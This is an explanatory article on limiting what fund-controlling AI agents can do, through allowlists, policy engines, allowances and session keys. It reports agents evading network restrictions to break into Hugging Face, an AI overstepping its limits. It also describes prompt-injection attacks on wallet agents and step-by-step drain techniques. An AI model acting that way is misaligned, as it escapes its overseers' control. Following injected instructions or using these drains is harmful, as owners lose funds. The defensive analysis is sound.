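# Permission and allowlist management for autonomous agents that control funds

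## How an agent is given the power to move money

An autonomous agent that controls funds is a program that can pay, trade or move assets without a person confirming each transaction. Owners usually limit it to a *permitted set* of actions that specifies the addresses it may pay, the functions it may call, how much it may move and until when. The *allowlist* is the part of the permitted set that names approved counterparties or programs, each of which is an *entry*. The system blocks the agent from dealing with anything not on the list. Managing permissions means deciding what goes on the list, how much each entry allows, who may add one and when to remove it.

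Banks have long offered the same arrangement. A company can register its payees with its bank and give a clerk the right to pay only those payees. It can also issue a card that works at a single merchant, up to a monthly limit. In both cases the bank or card issuer checks the payment, and the clerk cannot override the check. The arrangement works almost the same way for agents, except that mistakes can be harder to undo. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but normally nobody can reverse one on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many independent computers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000.

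Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software built on a large language model that holds assets or payment credentials and plans and carries out transactions without needing approval for each one. That excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines agents by what the software can do, so even a simple script can qualify if it has authority over a wallet. Gong's definition is more useful for permissions, because a spending cap works the same way whether a language model or a simple script proposed the payment. For the same reason, losses at exchanges and lending protocols that ran no AI agent can also offer lessons about agents.

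### From request to settlement

Suppose an owner tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 25 USDC, a digital token that the company Circle issues and redeems for one dollar each. The agent's language model cannot move money by itself. It produces a tool request that specifies the recipient, amount, token and network, and wallet software turns that request into a blockchain transaction.

The next steps vary by product, but the *Architecture* page for the agent wallet from MetaMask, a widely used wallet maker, describes a fairly typical sequence. The wallet service may first simulate the transaction by running it against the current state of the blockchain without committing the result, and it may scan the transaction for signs of fraud. It then compares the transaction with the owner's policies. If a policy requires a second confirmation or the scan flags the transaction, the transaction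 waits until the owner approves it on a phone or by email.

The software that makes this comparison is the *policy engine*. The American crypto exchange Coinbase offers developers one, called *Policy Engine*, that checks each request against an ordered list of "accept" and "reject" rules. The first rule that matches decides, so a broad "accept" placed above a narrow "reject" makes the narrow rule useless. A request that matches no rule fails.

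The transaction is signed only after this. A signature proves that the holder of the wallet's private key, a long secret number, authorised exactly this transaction. Most current agent wallets keep that key away from the agent. MetaMask's server wallet holds it in an isolated part of a server's hardware. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026), a guide from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, describes a design with two keys. The agent holds a key that only proves where its requests come from, while a separate custodian holds the wallet's private key and signs with it as long as the agent's session is valid.

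The signed transaction goes out to the network, whose computers add it to the ledger. At that point the payment has settled, and the supplier has the money.

### The parts of a contract call

USDC is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets when someone calls one of its functions. The contract keeps a table of who owns how much. To pay the supplier the 25 USDC, the agent's wallet sends a message to the USDC contract, not to the supplier's wallet. The message calls a function that lowers the agent's balance in the table by 25 and raises the supplier's by the same amount.

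A message of this kind has a target address, an amount of the blockchain's own currency (ether, or ETH, on Ethereum) and a data field. The data field opens with a short code for the function and continues with the function's arguments. A proposed Ethereum standard for agent wallets splits each action along the same lines, into target, value and data. For the invoice, the parts look like this:

| Part of the call | In the 25 USDC payment | What kind of rule can check it |
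|---|---|---|
| Target address | The USDC contract | Contract allowlist |
| Amount of ETH | 0 | Cap on ETH value |
| Function | `transfer` | List of permitted functions |
| Arguments | The supplier's address, and 25,000,000 (USDC counts in millionths) | Recipient list, token cap |

The supplier appears only in the last row. A contract allowlist checks the target address, which is the USDC contract whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief. A cap on ETH doesn't restrict the transfer either, because the transaction sends zero ETH. An owner who wants to control where the tokens go needs a rule that checks the arguments.

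The rule types in Coinbase's *Policy Engine* follow these divisions closely. One compares the target address with a list, another compares the ETH value with a limit, and a third reads the function and its arguments, if the arguments are simple types such as numbers and addresses. Coinbase's sample policy for developers accepts a transaction if it carries at most 1 ETH and its target is on the list. This rule limits both the payee and the amount of a plain ETH payment. But if a developer adds the USDC contract to the list, the rule accepts a transfer of any amount of USDC to anybody, because the transaction carries no ETH and its target is the USDC contract.

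Circle's agent wallet has separate rules for contracts and recipients. Its contract rules match the contract that the agent calls, and its recipient rules match the party that receives the tokens.

### Token allowances

Many blockchain services need to collect a customer's tokens at the moment they deliver something in return. For example, an exchange contract has to take the token a customer is selling before it hands over the one they are buying. ERC-20, the Ethereum standard that most tokens follow, provides two functions for this. The holder calls `approve(spender, amount)` to let another address take up to a stated amount, and that address calls `transferFrom(from, to, amount)` to take the tokens. The token contract records this standing permission, which is called a *token allowance*.

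Suppose an agent's wallet approves an exchange contract to spend up to 1,000 USDC. This sets an allowance but moves no money. When the exchange contract later calls `transferFrom` for 300, the token contract checks that 300 is within both the allowance and the wallet's balance. It then moves the tokens and lowers the allowance to 700. The remaining 700 stay available to the exchange contract because ERC-20 allowances have no expiry date. The exchange contract also chooses the `to` address, so the tokens can go to any account its code selects.

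Applications often request an unlimited allowance so that the customer doesn't have to approve a new one, and pay another fee, before every trade. In practice the amount is 2²⁵⁶ − 1, the largest number the field can hold, and many token contracts do not reduce an allowance of that size when the spender uses it. An unlimited USDC allowance covers all the USDC in the wallet today and any added later.

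Allowances are hard for policy engines to handle because the approval call that creates the risk moves no money. A cap that counted only outgoing transfers would count an unlimited approval as zero. Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, and advises owners to approve only what each spender needs. But its contract allowlist does not check the spender named in an approval. If the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can approve any spender unless a recipient rule prevents it. An entry's *reach*, everything the agent could bring about through it, may therefore be much wider than its name suggests.

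### Smart accounts, session keys and delegations

One private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, so an owner who gives that key to an agent sets no limits on what the agent can do with the account. A *smart account* is a smart contract that holds funds and runs its own checks before it acts, so it can apply different rules to different keys. Since 2025, an Ethereum change called EIP-7702 has also let an ordinary account point to a contract's code and behave like a smart account. The account keeps its old address, and the original key keeps its full power. MetaMask uses EIP-7702, for example, when a wallet has no ETH for the network fee. A relay submits the transaction and takes its fee from the tokens being sent.

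A *session key* is a limited key, usually with an expiry date, that lets an agent sign some transactions for the account. In Alchemy's version for app developers, the owner signs one authorisation that states what the session key may do, and the agent uses that key to sign everything afterwards. The authorisation can cap transfers of ETH or a named token, cap network fees, or restrict the key to one contract or certain functions. In Alchemy's example, the key can access one staking contract (which holds tokens as a deposit that earns rewards), has a cap of 100 USDC and expires after 24 hours. Alchemy also offers much wider permissions. "Contract access" lets the key call every function of the named contract, and "root" gives it full access to the account, which Alchemy calls very dangerous.

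Session keys are one form of *delegation*, a recorded grant that lets another key or contract act for a wallet. Two further Ethereum proposals are meant to make delegations work across different companies' wallets. ERC-7715 defines how an application asks a wallet for a permission, such as spending up to 50 USDC a week until December, which the owner can approve or refuse on the wallet's own screen. Under ERC-7710, the agent then presents the grant to a contract called a delegation manager, which checks the grant's terms and has the owner's account carry out the action.

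### Server rules and blockchain rules

A rule can run on the wallet provider's server or in a contract on the blockchain. Where it runs determines which transactions it applies to and who can change it.

A server checks a request before signing it or passing it on for signature. The Circle, Coinbase and MetaMask policies described here all work this way. A server can only stop requests that pass through it. BitGo, a custody company, tells customers that its wallet policies apply only to transactions involving BitGo's key, and that a transaction signed with the customer's user key and backup key bypasses them. Circle's policies have a similar gap because they do not cancel existing allowances, which a spender can draw on directly at the token contract without any request reaching Circle.

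A blockchain rule sits in the code of the smart account and runs whenever someone tries to use the permission, so switching to another app or relay does not get around it. The proposed Ethereum standard for agent wallets would store the whole policy this way: permitted actions, permitted and blocked contracts, a maximum per transaction, an optional daily maximum, and start and end dates for the authority. Changing the rule is not immediate because it takes a transaction, and the old permission still works until the network processes it. Alchemy therefore recommends a server check as the emergency stop, with the blockchain rule as a backup. Alchemy sells both kinds of product and its rankings of competitors deserve some suspicion, but the delay follows from how blockchains work.

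Rules kept on a server can be changed by the provider and by anyone who can act as the owner. Coinbase requires developers to use an access key with the specific right to modify policies, and an agent whose program holds such a key could presumably rewrite its own limits. Circle asks for a one-time code that it sends by email. BitGo locks a new whitelist on a self-custody wallet 48 hours after the whitelist is created, and then only BitGo's support staff can unlock it. Rules on the blockchain can be changed only with the owner's key or from whichever address the contract names as administrator. The company that wrote the wallet software can't change them unless the contract allows it. That protects the owner against the company, but an owner who loses the key may have nobody to turn to.

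### What current agent wallets let an owner set

Coinbase has two ready-made wallets for agents. The simpler one, described in Coinbase's *FAQ*, can only pay for online services. The other, *Agentic Wallet CLI*, can also send money to addresses and trade tokens. MetaMask has one agent wallet with two settings, Guard Mode and Beast Mode, which are compared in MetaMask's *Trading modes*.

| Wallet | What the owner can list | Limits | Starting point |
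|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Contracts and recipients, to allow or to block, separately for each blockchain | Per transaction, day, week and month, for USDC and EURC (its euro token) | 100 USDC a month; the owner adds any address lists |
| Coinbase, payments only | No payees by name | Per call and per session | Owner sets the amounts by hand |
| Coinbase, command line | No payees by name; Coinbase screens transfers against sanctions lists | Per transaction and per session | Owner configures the caps |
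| MetaMask, Guard Mode | Networks, addresses and token recipients | Total outflow in any 24 hours | Owner picks the mode at set-up |
| MetaMask, Beast Mode | Nothing | No outflow limit | Owner picks the mode at set-up |

Circle's default settings cap how much an agent can send but let it send to any address. An owner who changes nothing risks about 100 USDC a month, which is sensible for a new wallet. But the cap covers only USDC and EURC, so it does not protect other tokens in the wallet. Circle recommends adding a contract allowlist on every blockchain the agent uses, which the owner has to do one blockchain at a time.

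The simpler Coinbase wallet restricts the kind of payment. According to Coinbase, the agent cannot raise its own limits or send funds to arbitrary addresses, and can pay only for services that use x402. In this payment protocol, as Mao and colleagues describe it, a web server answers a request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent then pays and repeats the request. Coinbase also tells users that they can set up their own x402 services and that agents can pay any compatible service, so a fraudulent seller could set one up too. The main protection is therefore the spending caps (Coinbase's examples are 5 cents a call and 5 dollars a session), and whether the buyer gets a refund is up to the seller.

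Circle rejects a request that breaks a rule, whereas MetaMask's Guard Mode asks the owner to approve it, so MetaMask's allowlists determine what the agent can do without permission. The owner sets a 24-hour limit at the first transaction, according to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, and a transaction that would exceed it needs a second confirmation. Beast Mode removes the allowlists and the limit but still scans for malicious transactions. MetaMask recommends Guard Mode for most users. Owners can switch modes by running the set-up command again, according to MetaMask's *Use the CLI directly*. Neither mode applies to owners who bring their own key instead of using the server wallet.

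### Why the limits sit outside the model

A conventional payment program follows its code. A language model also responds to the text it reads, and it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from those someone else has planted in a web page or an invoice, an attack called *prompt injection*. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists user messages, websites, retrieved documents, tool outputs and blockchain token metadata among the possible channels. An agent that manages money reads most of these in its work. Marino and Juels report that AIxbt, a popular agent that held cryptocurrency, sent about $100,000 worth of it to an attacker after a command injection attack.

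*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and should enforce limits outside it. A separate mechanism, which the paper calls a reference monitor, checks every requested action against a written policy. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls the model a "completely untrusted component" and compares it with an office worker who may fall for a phishing email. The computer needs protection even if the worker is not malicious. In an agent wallet, the policy engine or the smart account serves as the reference monitor.

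Models are getting better at resisting such attacks, but they still fail against some. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models, each of which operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of them containing planted instructions. Both models ignored an invoice with a swapped address and an advertisement for a fake trading pool. But both were fooled by false documentation and proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (bridges are services that move assets between blockchains). The allowlist blocked the deposit. A guard that relied on another language model's judgement let an equivalent scripted transaction through in both versions tested. The test had only twenty runs, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

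*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest, with 6,500 dollars in prizes, in which participants tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to break its rules. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a fixed check between the model and the payment tool. In the three settings that had a list of approved recipients, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs, about one in 550. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, while more than 25,000 permitted payments still went through. Two of the 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the forbidden transfers, so the one-in-550 rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve. Uchibeke also works for the company that makes the check. Still, the result is to be expected from a correctly configured list, because persuading the model does not change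 how the check compares a recipient with the list.

A harder objection is that a capable agent may attack the check itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, got around their network restrictions through a shared software-package service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every action must pass through the monitor. The restrictions blocked direct connections, but the package service could make connections on the agents' behalf. I find this explanation plausible, but it means the case for outside limits depends on how well the builder knows all the ways around them. A wallet has such routes too, such as a backup key or an old allowance.

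Even a check that nobody can bypass enforces only the rules the owner wrote down. A check on the recipient, for example, does not establish whether the owner wanted the payment. On Uchibeke's strictest setting that still allowed payments, the agent could pay a single approved recipient, up to a cap and with the right codes. Of the 1,293 attack messages written for that setting, 809 led all fourteen models to request a payment, and each of those requests resulted in a payment to the approved recipient. Uchibeke does not count these payments as failures because the policy permitted documented transfers to that recipient.

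## Why one added entry can open more than itself

An allowlist shows which contracts an agent may call, but it is harder to see where the money could end up. A contract that the agent calls may call other contracts, and one permitted call may supply the money that the next one spends. A new entry can therefore expose funds that neither the old list nor the entry alone would have exposed.

### Permission and reach

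Security researchers described this gap before blockchains existed. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to objects it can access directly, from its authority, which covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, neither of them breaks a rule, and Bob has the authority to read the file without gaining permission.

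An agent's permitted set corresponds to permission, and its reach to authority. The old security advice to give each program the "least privilege" it needs leaves unclear which of the two an owner should minimise, and Miller and Shapiro consider the difference enormous.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), examines how programs written by different people, when combined so that they can cooperate, may instead interfere with each other in ways nobody anticipated. A wallet's allowlist often combines programs in this way, since the lending pool, the exchange and the token on it may come from three different teams. Miller defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions and separates what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do. An owner should care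 about what may eventually be possible, because an attacker who controls an agent can have it take several steps.

Reach can be written as a function R(P) of the permitted set P, which contains every call the policy engine would allow. R(P) is the set of all outcomes that some sequence of those calls could lead to, where an outcome is a record of who holds what at the end. It also depends on the current balances, the code of the contracts involved, and anything other people can do in the meantime.

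Now add an entry e. The agent doesn't have to use all its permissions, so everything it could bring about with P alone, or with e alone, is still possible:

R(P) ∪ R({e}) ⊆ R(P ∪ {e})

The right-hand side is often larger, because a sequence can mix old calls with new ones. Suppose an agent has 100,000 USDC in a lending pool and an empty wallet. P only lets the agent withdraw from the pool to its own wallet, and the new entry e lets it pay address X from the wallet. The money can't leave the pool or the wallet under P alone, and the agent has nothing to pay with under e alone, but with both it can withdraw everything and send it to X.

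### Adding an exchange router

In a more realistic case, an agent manages 100,000 USDC, with 60,000 in a lending pool and 40,000 in its wallet. The agent may use only the pool, which always pays withdrawals back to the agent's wallet. As long as the pool works as intended, an attacker who takes control of the agent can waste money on network fees by making it deposit and withdraw repeatedly, but can't take the USDC.

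The owner now wants the agent to trade, and adds an exchange router to the allowlist. The router is a contract that collects one token from a customer, trades it through one or more pools and delivers another. The entry must also let the agent set a token allowance for the router. A typical swap function takes the amount to sell, the smallest amount the customer will accept in return, the route, the recipient's address and a deadline. The caller can choose any recipient because some customers want the proceeds in a different wallet.

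Suppose the owner's rules check that the target is the router and that the transaction carries no ETH, but don't check the arguments. An attacker who controls the agent can then proceed as follows:

1. The agent withdraws 60,000 USDC from the lending pool to its wallet, as it always could.
2. It approves the router to spend 100,000 USDC.
3. It calls the swap function to sell 100,000 USDC for ETH, with the attacker's address as the recipient.
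4. The router collects the USDC, makes the trade and sends the ETH to the attacker.

Every one of these calls passes the owner's rules. The amount at risk depends on the combination:

| What the agent may use | USDC that a thief could take |
|---|---|
| Lending pool only | 0 |
| Router only | 40,000 |
| Lending pool and router | 100,000 |

The lending pool added 60,000 USDC to the amount at risk, but only once the owner had added the router to the allowlist. That single entry expanded the possible recipients from the agent's own wallet to every address on the blockchain.

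### Losing money through the price

Requiring the recipient to be the agent's own wallet ensures that a swap's proceeds go to the right place, but an attacker can still take the money by making the agent pay too much.

Many trading pools on blockchains set their prices with a constant-product formula. The pool holds x units of one token and y of another, and each trade must leave the product x · y unchanged, apart from fees. A trader who pays in an amount a of the first token therefore receives

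y · a / (x + a)

of the second. The larger the trade is compared with the pool, the worse the price.

An attacker can create a worthless token at almost no cost and open a pool with 1,000 USDC and 1,000 of the tokens. The product of the two balances is 1,000,000. If the agent pays in 100,000 USDC, the pool holds 101,000 USDC and must keep 1,000,000 / 101,000, or about 9.9, tokens to preserve that product. The other 990 go to the agent's wallet, as the recipient rule requires. Because the attacker supplied all of the pool's liquidity, they own everything in it and can now withdraw the 101,000 USDC, which is their original 1,000 plus the agent's 100,000.

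| USDC paid in | Tokens received | Average price per token, in USDC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 909.1 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 990.1 | 101 |

The agent loses everything in this example because the tokens are worthless, but a thin pool is dangerous even for a sound token. If the tokens were worth a dollar each elsewhere, the agent would get about $990 worth for its $100,000. Anyone who held the token could then sell it to the pool at the inflated price. A list of reputable tokens would keep out the worthless one, but wouldn't prevent an oversized trade in a tiny pool.

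As a safeguard, the swap function takes a minimum acceptable amount in return. But the agent sets this minimum itself, so an attacker who controls the agent can have it enter zero. The minimum protects against poor market prices, but it doesn't protect against an attacker's instructions unless a check outside the agent sets the price or the minimum.

An attacker may not need to control the trader. *The DRLVaultV3 Exploit*, by the blockchain security company Verichains, describes a 2025 attack on a vault that kept its holdings balanced between USDC and WETH, a token version of ether. The attacker borrowed about 14 million USDC and bought large amounts of WETH with it, which distorted the price. Verichains blames the vault's handling of slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trade gets. The attacker's address was tagged "white hat", the label for hackers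 who find flaws without meaning to keep the money, and Verichains expected the vault to recover its funds. An AI agent that trades in the same pools depends on prices that strangers can move in the same way, though no AI agent took part in this attack.

### The confused deputy

The lending pool and the router in these examples both work correctly. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the best-known account of how a new permission can make a correct program dangerous. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that let customers name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file of its own, so it let the compiler write to any file in the directory where the compiler was stored. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination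 for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The compiler was meant to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy calls it a confused deputy for this reason.

Hardy also considers some simple repairs and finds none that works. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write to the directory at all, but some customers might have good reason to put their output there. The code for the debugging output was correct when written. In Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the new permission, and to notice this in advance someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An owner who adds an entry to an agent's allowlist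 is in much the same position. Even if the new entry and the existing rules are each fine on their own, somebody has to recheck those rules with the new entry in mind.

Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one on.

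Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs access to all the user's files in order to open whichever ones the user names. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the system opens the two files first and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. An unlimited token allowance is more like `cp`, because it gives access to the whole balance for one trade.

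An agent that pays invoices can easily become a confused deputy, because it spends with its owner's authority but takes the payee's address from a document someone else wrote. A contract can also be a confused deputy if many users have given it allowances and it takes instructions from anybody.

### A token on the router list at Rubic

Rubic is a service that searches many exchanges and blockchains for the best way to swap one token for another. Its users gave token allowances to a contract called RubicProxy, which passed each swap on to a router. The December 2022 attack on Rubic did not involve an AI agent, but it shows how adding a single entry to an allowlist can widen what existing permissions allow.

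According to the security firm SlowMist's analysis, as summarised in ChainCatcher's *Slow Mist* (2022), a customer who called RubicProxy named the router and supplied the data for the call. RubicProxy checked that the router was on its list, then called it with whatever data the customer had supplied. Rubic had put the USDC contract on that list, so an attacker could name USDC as the router and supply data that called its `transferFrom` function to move funds from a victim's wallet to the attacker's own address. The transfer went through because the caller was RubicProxy, which had an allowance from the victim.

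In a statement quoted at the time by International Business Times, Rubic confirmed that the cause was the listing of the USDC address, which it said some of its providers had required. Rubic also promised compensation for 49 affected addresses. International Business Times put the loss at $1.41 million, while *Rubic Hack*, a later account from Revoke.cash, a company that sells tools for cancelling allowances, gives $1.51 million.

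Security firms disagreed about the cause. SlowMist identified the listing of USDC as the root cause. Beosin blamed the missing check on the data that customers supplied, according to ChainCatcher's *Beosin*. It is hard to single out either fault, because the attacker could call `transferFrom` on the USDC contract only if USDC was on the list and RubicProxy allowed calls that weren't genuine swaps. The affected contracts can't be changed, as Revoke.cash notes, so their code was the same before and after Rubic listed USDC. As with Hardy's compiler, a new permission made old code unsafe.

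The list did limit the attacker to taking USDC, since that was the token contract on it. Having no allowlist can be worse than having one with a badly chosen entry. Verichains' *SwapNet Exploit Analysis* describes a similar attack in January 2026 on SwapNet, another service that finds routes for swaps. SwapNet let customers choose their own routers and had no list of permitted targets, and an attacker put a token's address where a router's belonged. The loss was about $13.4 million across several blockchains.

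For someone running an agent, the most worrying part of the Rubic case is that the victims did nothing on the day. An agent wallet with an old allowance to RubicProxy would have lost its USDC without any request reaching its policy engine, because Rubic had extended the wallet's reach by changing its own list. The definition of R(P) therefore has to include what other people can do, not only the calls an agent is likely to make.

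### A trading key that could fund a pool at Lighter

Lighter is an Ethereum-based exchange for perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date. Traders can create API keys, which let their software trade and carry out account operations without a person approving each transaction. These keys resemble an agent's session keys. On 16 November 2026, an attacker used an API key to take money out of a trader's account. Published reports attribute the theft to a leaked key and don't mention an AI agent.

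The key leaked through the account's signatures, which Lighter made public. Every signature requires a nonce, a secret number that the signer must use only once. The trader's signing software, which didn't come from Lighter, had reused nonces. A signature is in effect an equation with two unknowns, the nonce and the private key, so two signatures with the same nonce and key provide enough equations to solve for both.

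The attacker then had a key that could move money into public pools, which are shared funds on the exchange that anyone can buy into. Lighter's post-mortem, as reported by The Block, describes these steps:

1. The attacker used the trader's account to open a new public pool.
2. From a separate account, the attacker bought shares in the pool.
3. The attacker transferred the trader's money into the pool without creating any new shares, so each existing share became more valuable.
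4. The attacker redeemed the shares and withdrew the money.

Protos' *Tether-backed Abraxas may have lost $17M in Lighter API leak* relays an unconfirmed account in which the attacker bought 99.99% of the pool for roughly $10,000, then moved the trader's money into it $1 million at a time. With that stake, each transfer would have added $999,900 to the value of the attacker's shares.

The attacker used the trader's key to move money into a pool, then withdrew it through their own account with permissions that any customer has. Because the key never sent money directly to the attacker, a rule that checked recipients against a list of known thieves' addresses would have found nothing to block. Someone reviewing the key's permissions might also have taken "transfer to a public pool" for a kind of investment, which it normally is. Lighter said that its protocol and smart contracts were not affected,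 which may well be right, because the theft needed only a stolen key and features that worked as designed.

Early reports mixed together several amounts of money that need to be kept apart:

| Amount | What it refers to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| About $10.4 million | A withdrawal of USDC from Lighter's Ethereum contract | The analytics firm Bitquery traced it on the blockchain |
| $15.5 million | The total loss | Outside analysts estimated it, and Lighter did not confirm it |
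| About $5 million | USDC returned to the trader | Lighter announced it |

Coin Insider's *Lighter Restores Withdrawals and Returned 5 Million USDC* reports that the withdrawal took place at 10:11 UTC and that the receiving wallet converted the USDC to ether. UA.News' *Crypto exchange Lighter halts withdrawals after $10.4 mln withdrawal* reports that the conversion happened within minutes and that 1,920 ETH, worth about $3.5 million, then passed through 12 wallets to another exchange. The $5 million probably came from a second withdrawal that Lighter stopped, since the company had paused withdrawals and spoken of recovering funds from "an additional withdrawal attempt." As Coin Insider points out, it doesn't show that anyone recovered money that had already left. The $10.4 million and the $5 million add up to $15.4 million, close to the analysts' estimate, so the estimate may include the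 money returned to the trader. If so, the net loss would be nearer to $10 million, but Lighter has not published a total.

Lighter immediately changed the permissions so that moving money into a public pool requires a signature from the trader's wallet as well as the API key. It also stopped publishing the signatures that API keys produce. Coin Insider reports that Lighter plans further measures, including allowlists of the IP addresses that can use a key, permissions that traders can set for each key, limits on which markets a key can trade in, and monitoring for reused nonces.

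Only some of these measures limit what a stolen key can do. Hiding the signatures and watching for reused nonces only make a key harder to steal. The wallet signature removes the route this attacker used. The limits on markets may matter more than they seem to, because a thief could still take money with a key that can only trade. In a market with few other traders, they could use it to buy from their own second account at an absurd price, much as in the pool with 1,000 USDC.

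### Whether anyone can calculate the reach in advance

There are limits to how well software can work out everything a proposed entry opens. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) contains a famous result about these limits, based on a general model of access rights. In the model, a table records which rights each user or program has over each object. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. Commands can also create and delete users, programs and objects. The "safety" question is whether, from a given starting table, someone could ever acquire a particular right they are not supposed to have.

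Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system that fits the model. The commands are flexible enough for the table to imitate any computer program, with a right leaking exactly when the program reaches a certain point. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could therefore also predict whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

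Miller and Shapiro write that the theorem shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules for which no general method can decide whether a system is safe. They reject the common reading that nobody can ever establish that a system is safe. Harrison and colleagues themselves found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. If commands can't create anything new, for instance, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents, so a computer could in principle check them all. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

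The form of a wallet's permitted set affects whether a person can analyse what the agent could do. This is feasible if the agent may call only three functions with fixed recipients, but not if it may call any contract, because anyone can publish new contracts containing almost any program. Simulating a transaction before signing it doesn't solve this, because the simulation covers only that transaction, while the agent's reach includes every sequence of transactions that could follow.

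An owner can still use cautious estimates. Miller and Shapiro describe one that considers only who may call whom and assumes that every program may do anything in its power. The result is either "no" or "maybe", and a "no" is reliable. For the lending pool the result would be "maybe", since a hostile pool could send the deposits anywhere. An estimate that also considers what the pool's code does is tighter and can turn the "maybe" into a "no". It holds only while the code stays the same, which isn't guaranteed for many approved contracts.

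The 1976 result also concerns rights, not prices. In the example with the worthless token, nobody gains a new right over the agent's wallet. The agent makes a terrible purchase, which even a perfect answer to the safety question would not have revealed.

### Whether careful vetting of each entry is enough

A sceptic could reply that this just describes poor vetting, and that a competent reviewer would have noticed that the router's recipient was unrestricted and that USDC was not a router. On this view, owners can check each entry properly before adding it, without needing a theory of combinations.

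Several of the losses above would not have happened if somebody had read one function more carefully, but a reviewer also has to ask what the calling contract could do once the new entry is added. At Rubic, a reviewer who asked whether the USDC contract was trustworthy would probably have approved it, because USDC is a widely used token. But what RubicProxy could do once it was able to call USDC depended on two things that do not appear in the USDC contract's code: RubicProxy let callers choose the call data, and its users had given it allowances.

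Judging an entry by current conditions can also be misleading. In the example of the agent with the empty wallet, permission to pay address X looks harmless when the owner grants it, because the agent has nothing to pay with. It becomes dangerous once the agent withdraws from the lending pool.

An owner can't realistically check every combination of entries, because a list of 20 has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and the order of the calls matters as well. Instead, the owner can often choose a condition that must always hold, such as "all the money is in the agent's wallet or in a contract that will return it only there", and check each entry against it separately. If each permitted call keeps the condition true whenever it was true before, and other people's actions can't break it, then no sequence of permitted calls can break it. The lending pool passes this check.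 The payment to X fails even though the wallet is empty today, because the reviewer must also consider the situation in which it is full. The router with a free recipient fails as well. At Lighter, a transfer into a pool that gave the trader no shares in return would have failed a similar condition.

So the sceptic is right that an owner can vet entries one by one, provided that each check covers every situation the rest of the permitted set could produce. That takes much more work than confirming that a contract is reputable and free of bugs. It is also hard to tell how much of this work existing tools do. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, find that proposals for controlling what AI agents may do are hard to compare because they have no shared formal basis. They suggest defining security as a game against an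 attacker with stated powers, and prove that within their framework a designer can split a system's objectives into parts and handle them separately. Their proof concerns an AI system's objectives, not entries on a wallet's allowlist, so it doesn't replace the owner's checks, but a similar proof for allowlists would be useful.

Some conditions that look sensible for a single call also fail to limit the combined effect of many calls. For example, a rule that no trade may lose more than 1% of the wallet's value still allows an agent to make 100 trades that each lose exactly 1%, which would turn 100,000 USDC into about 36,600.

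## Approved contracts that change after approval

An allowlist identifies a contract by its address. Once an owner approves the address, the policy engine allows calls to it regardless of what the contract does. But the safety of the funds depends on the contract's behavior, which can change while the address stays the same. For example, an owner may correctly establish in March that a lending pool returns deposits only to the agent's wallet, but a change to the contract in April could allow withdrawals to other addresses.

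To judge how long such a finding will hold, the owner has to check the code behind the address, who can change that code or its settings, and the other contracts it calls. On Ethereum, a contract's own code normally can't change after publication, so developers who want to fix bugs or add features later write contracts that get part of their behaviour from elsewhere.

### Upgradeable proxies

Upgradeable contracts are usually split in two. The *proxy* has the permanent address and holds the money and records, while a second contract, the *implementation*, contains the logic. When someone calls the proxy, it looks up the implementation's address in its own storage and runs that contract's code with the `delegatecall` instruction. The code runs as if it were the proxy's own, so it can spend the proxy's balance, and its calls to other contracts come from the proxy's address. To upgrade the contract,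 an administrator replaces the stored address, and the next call runs the new code.

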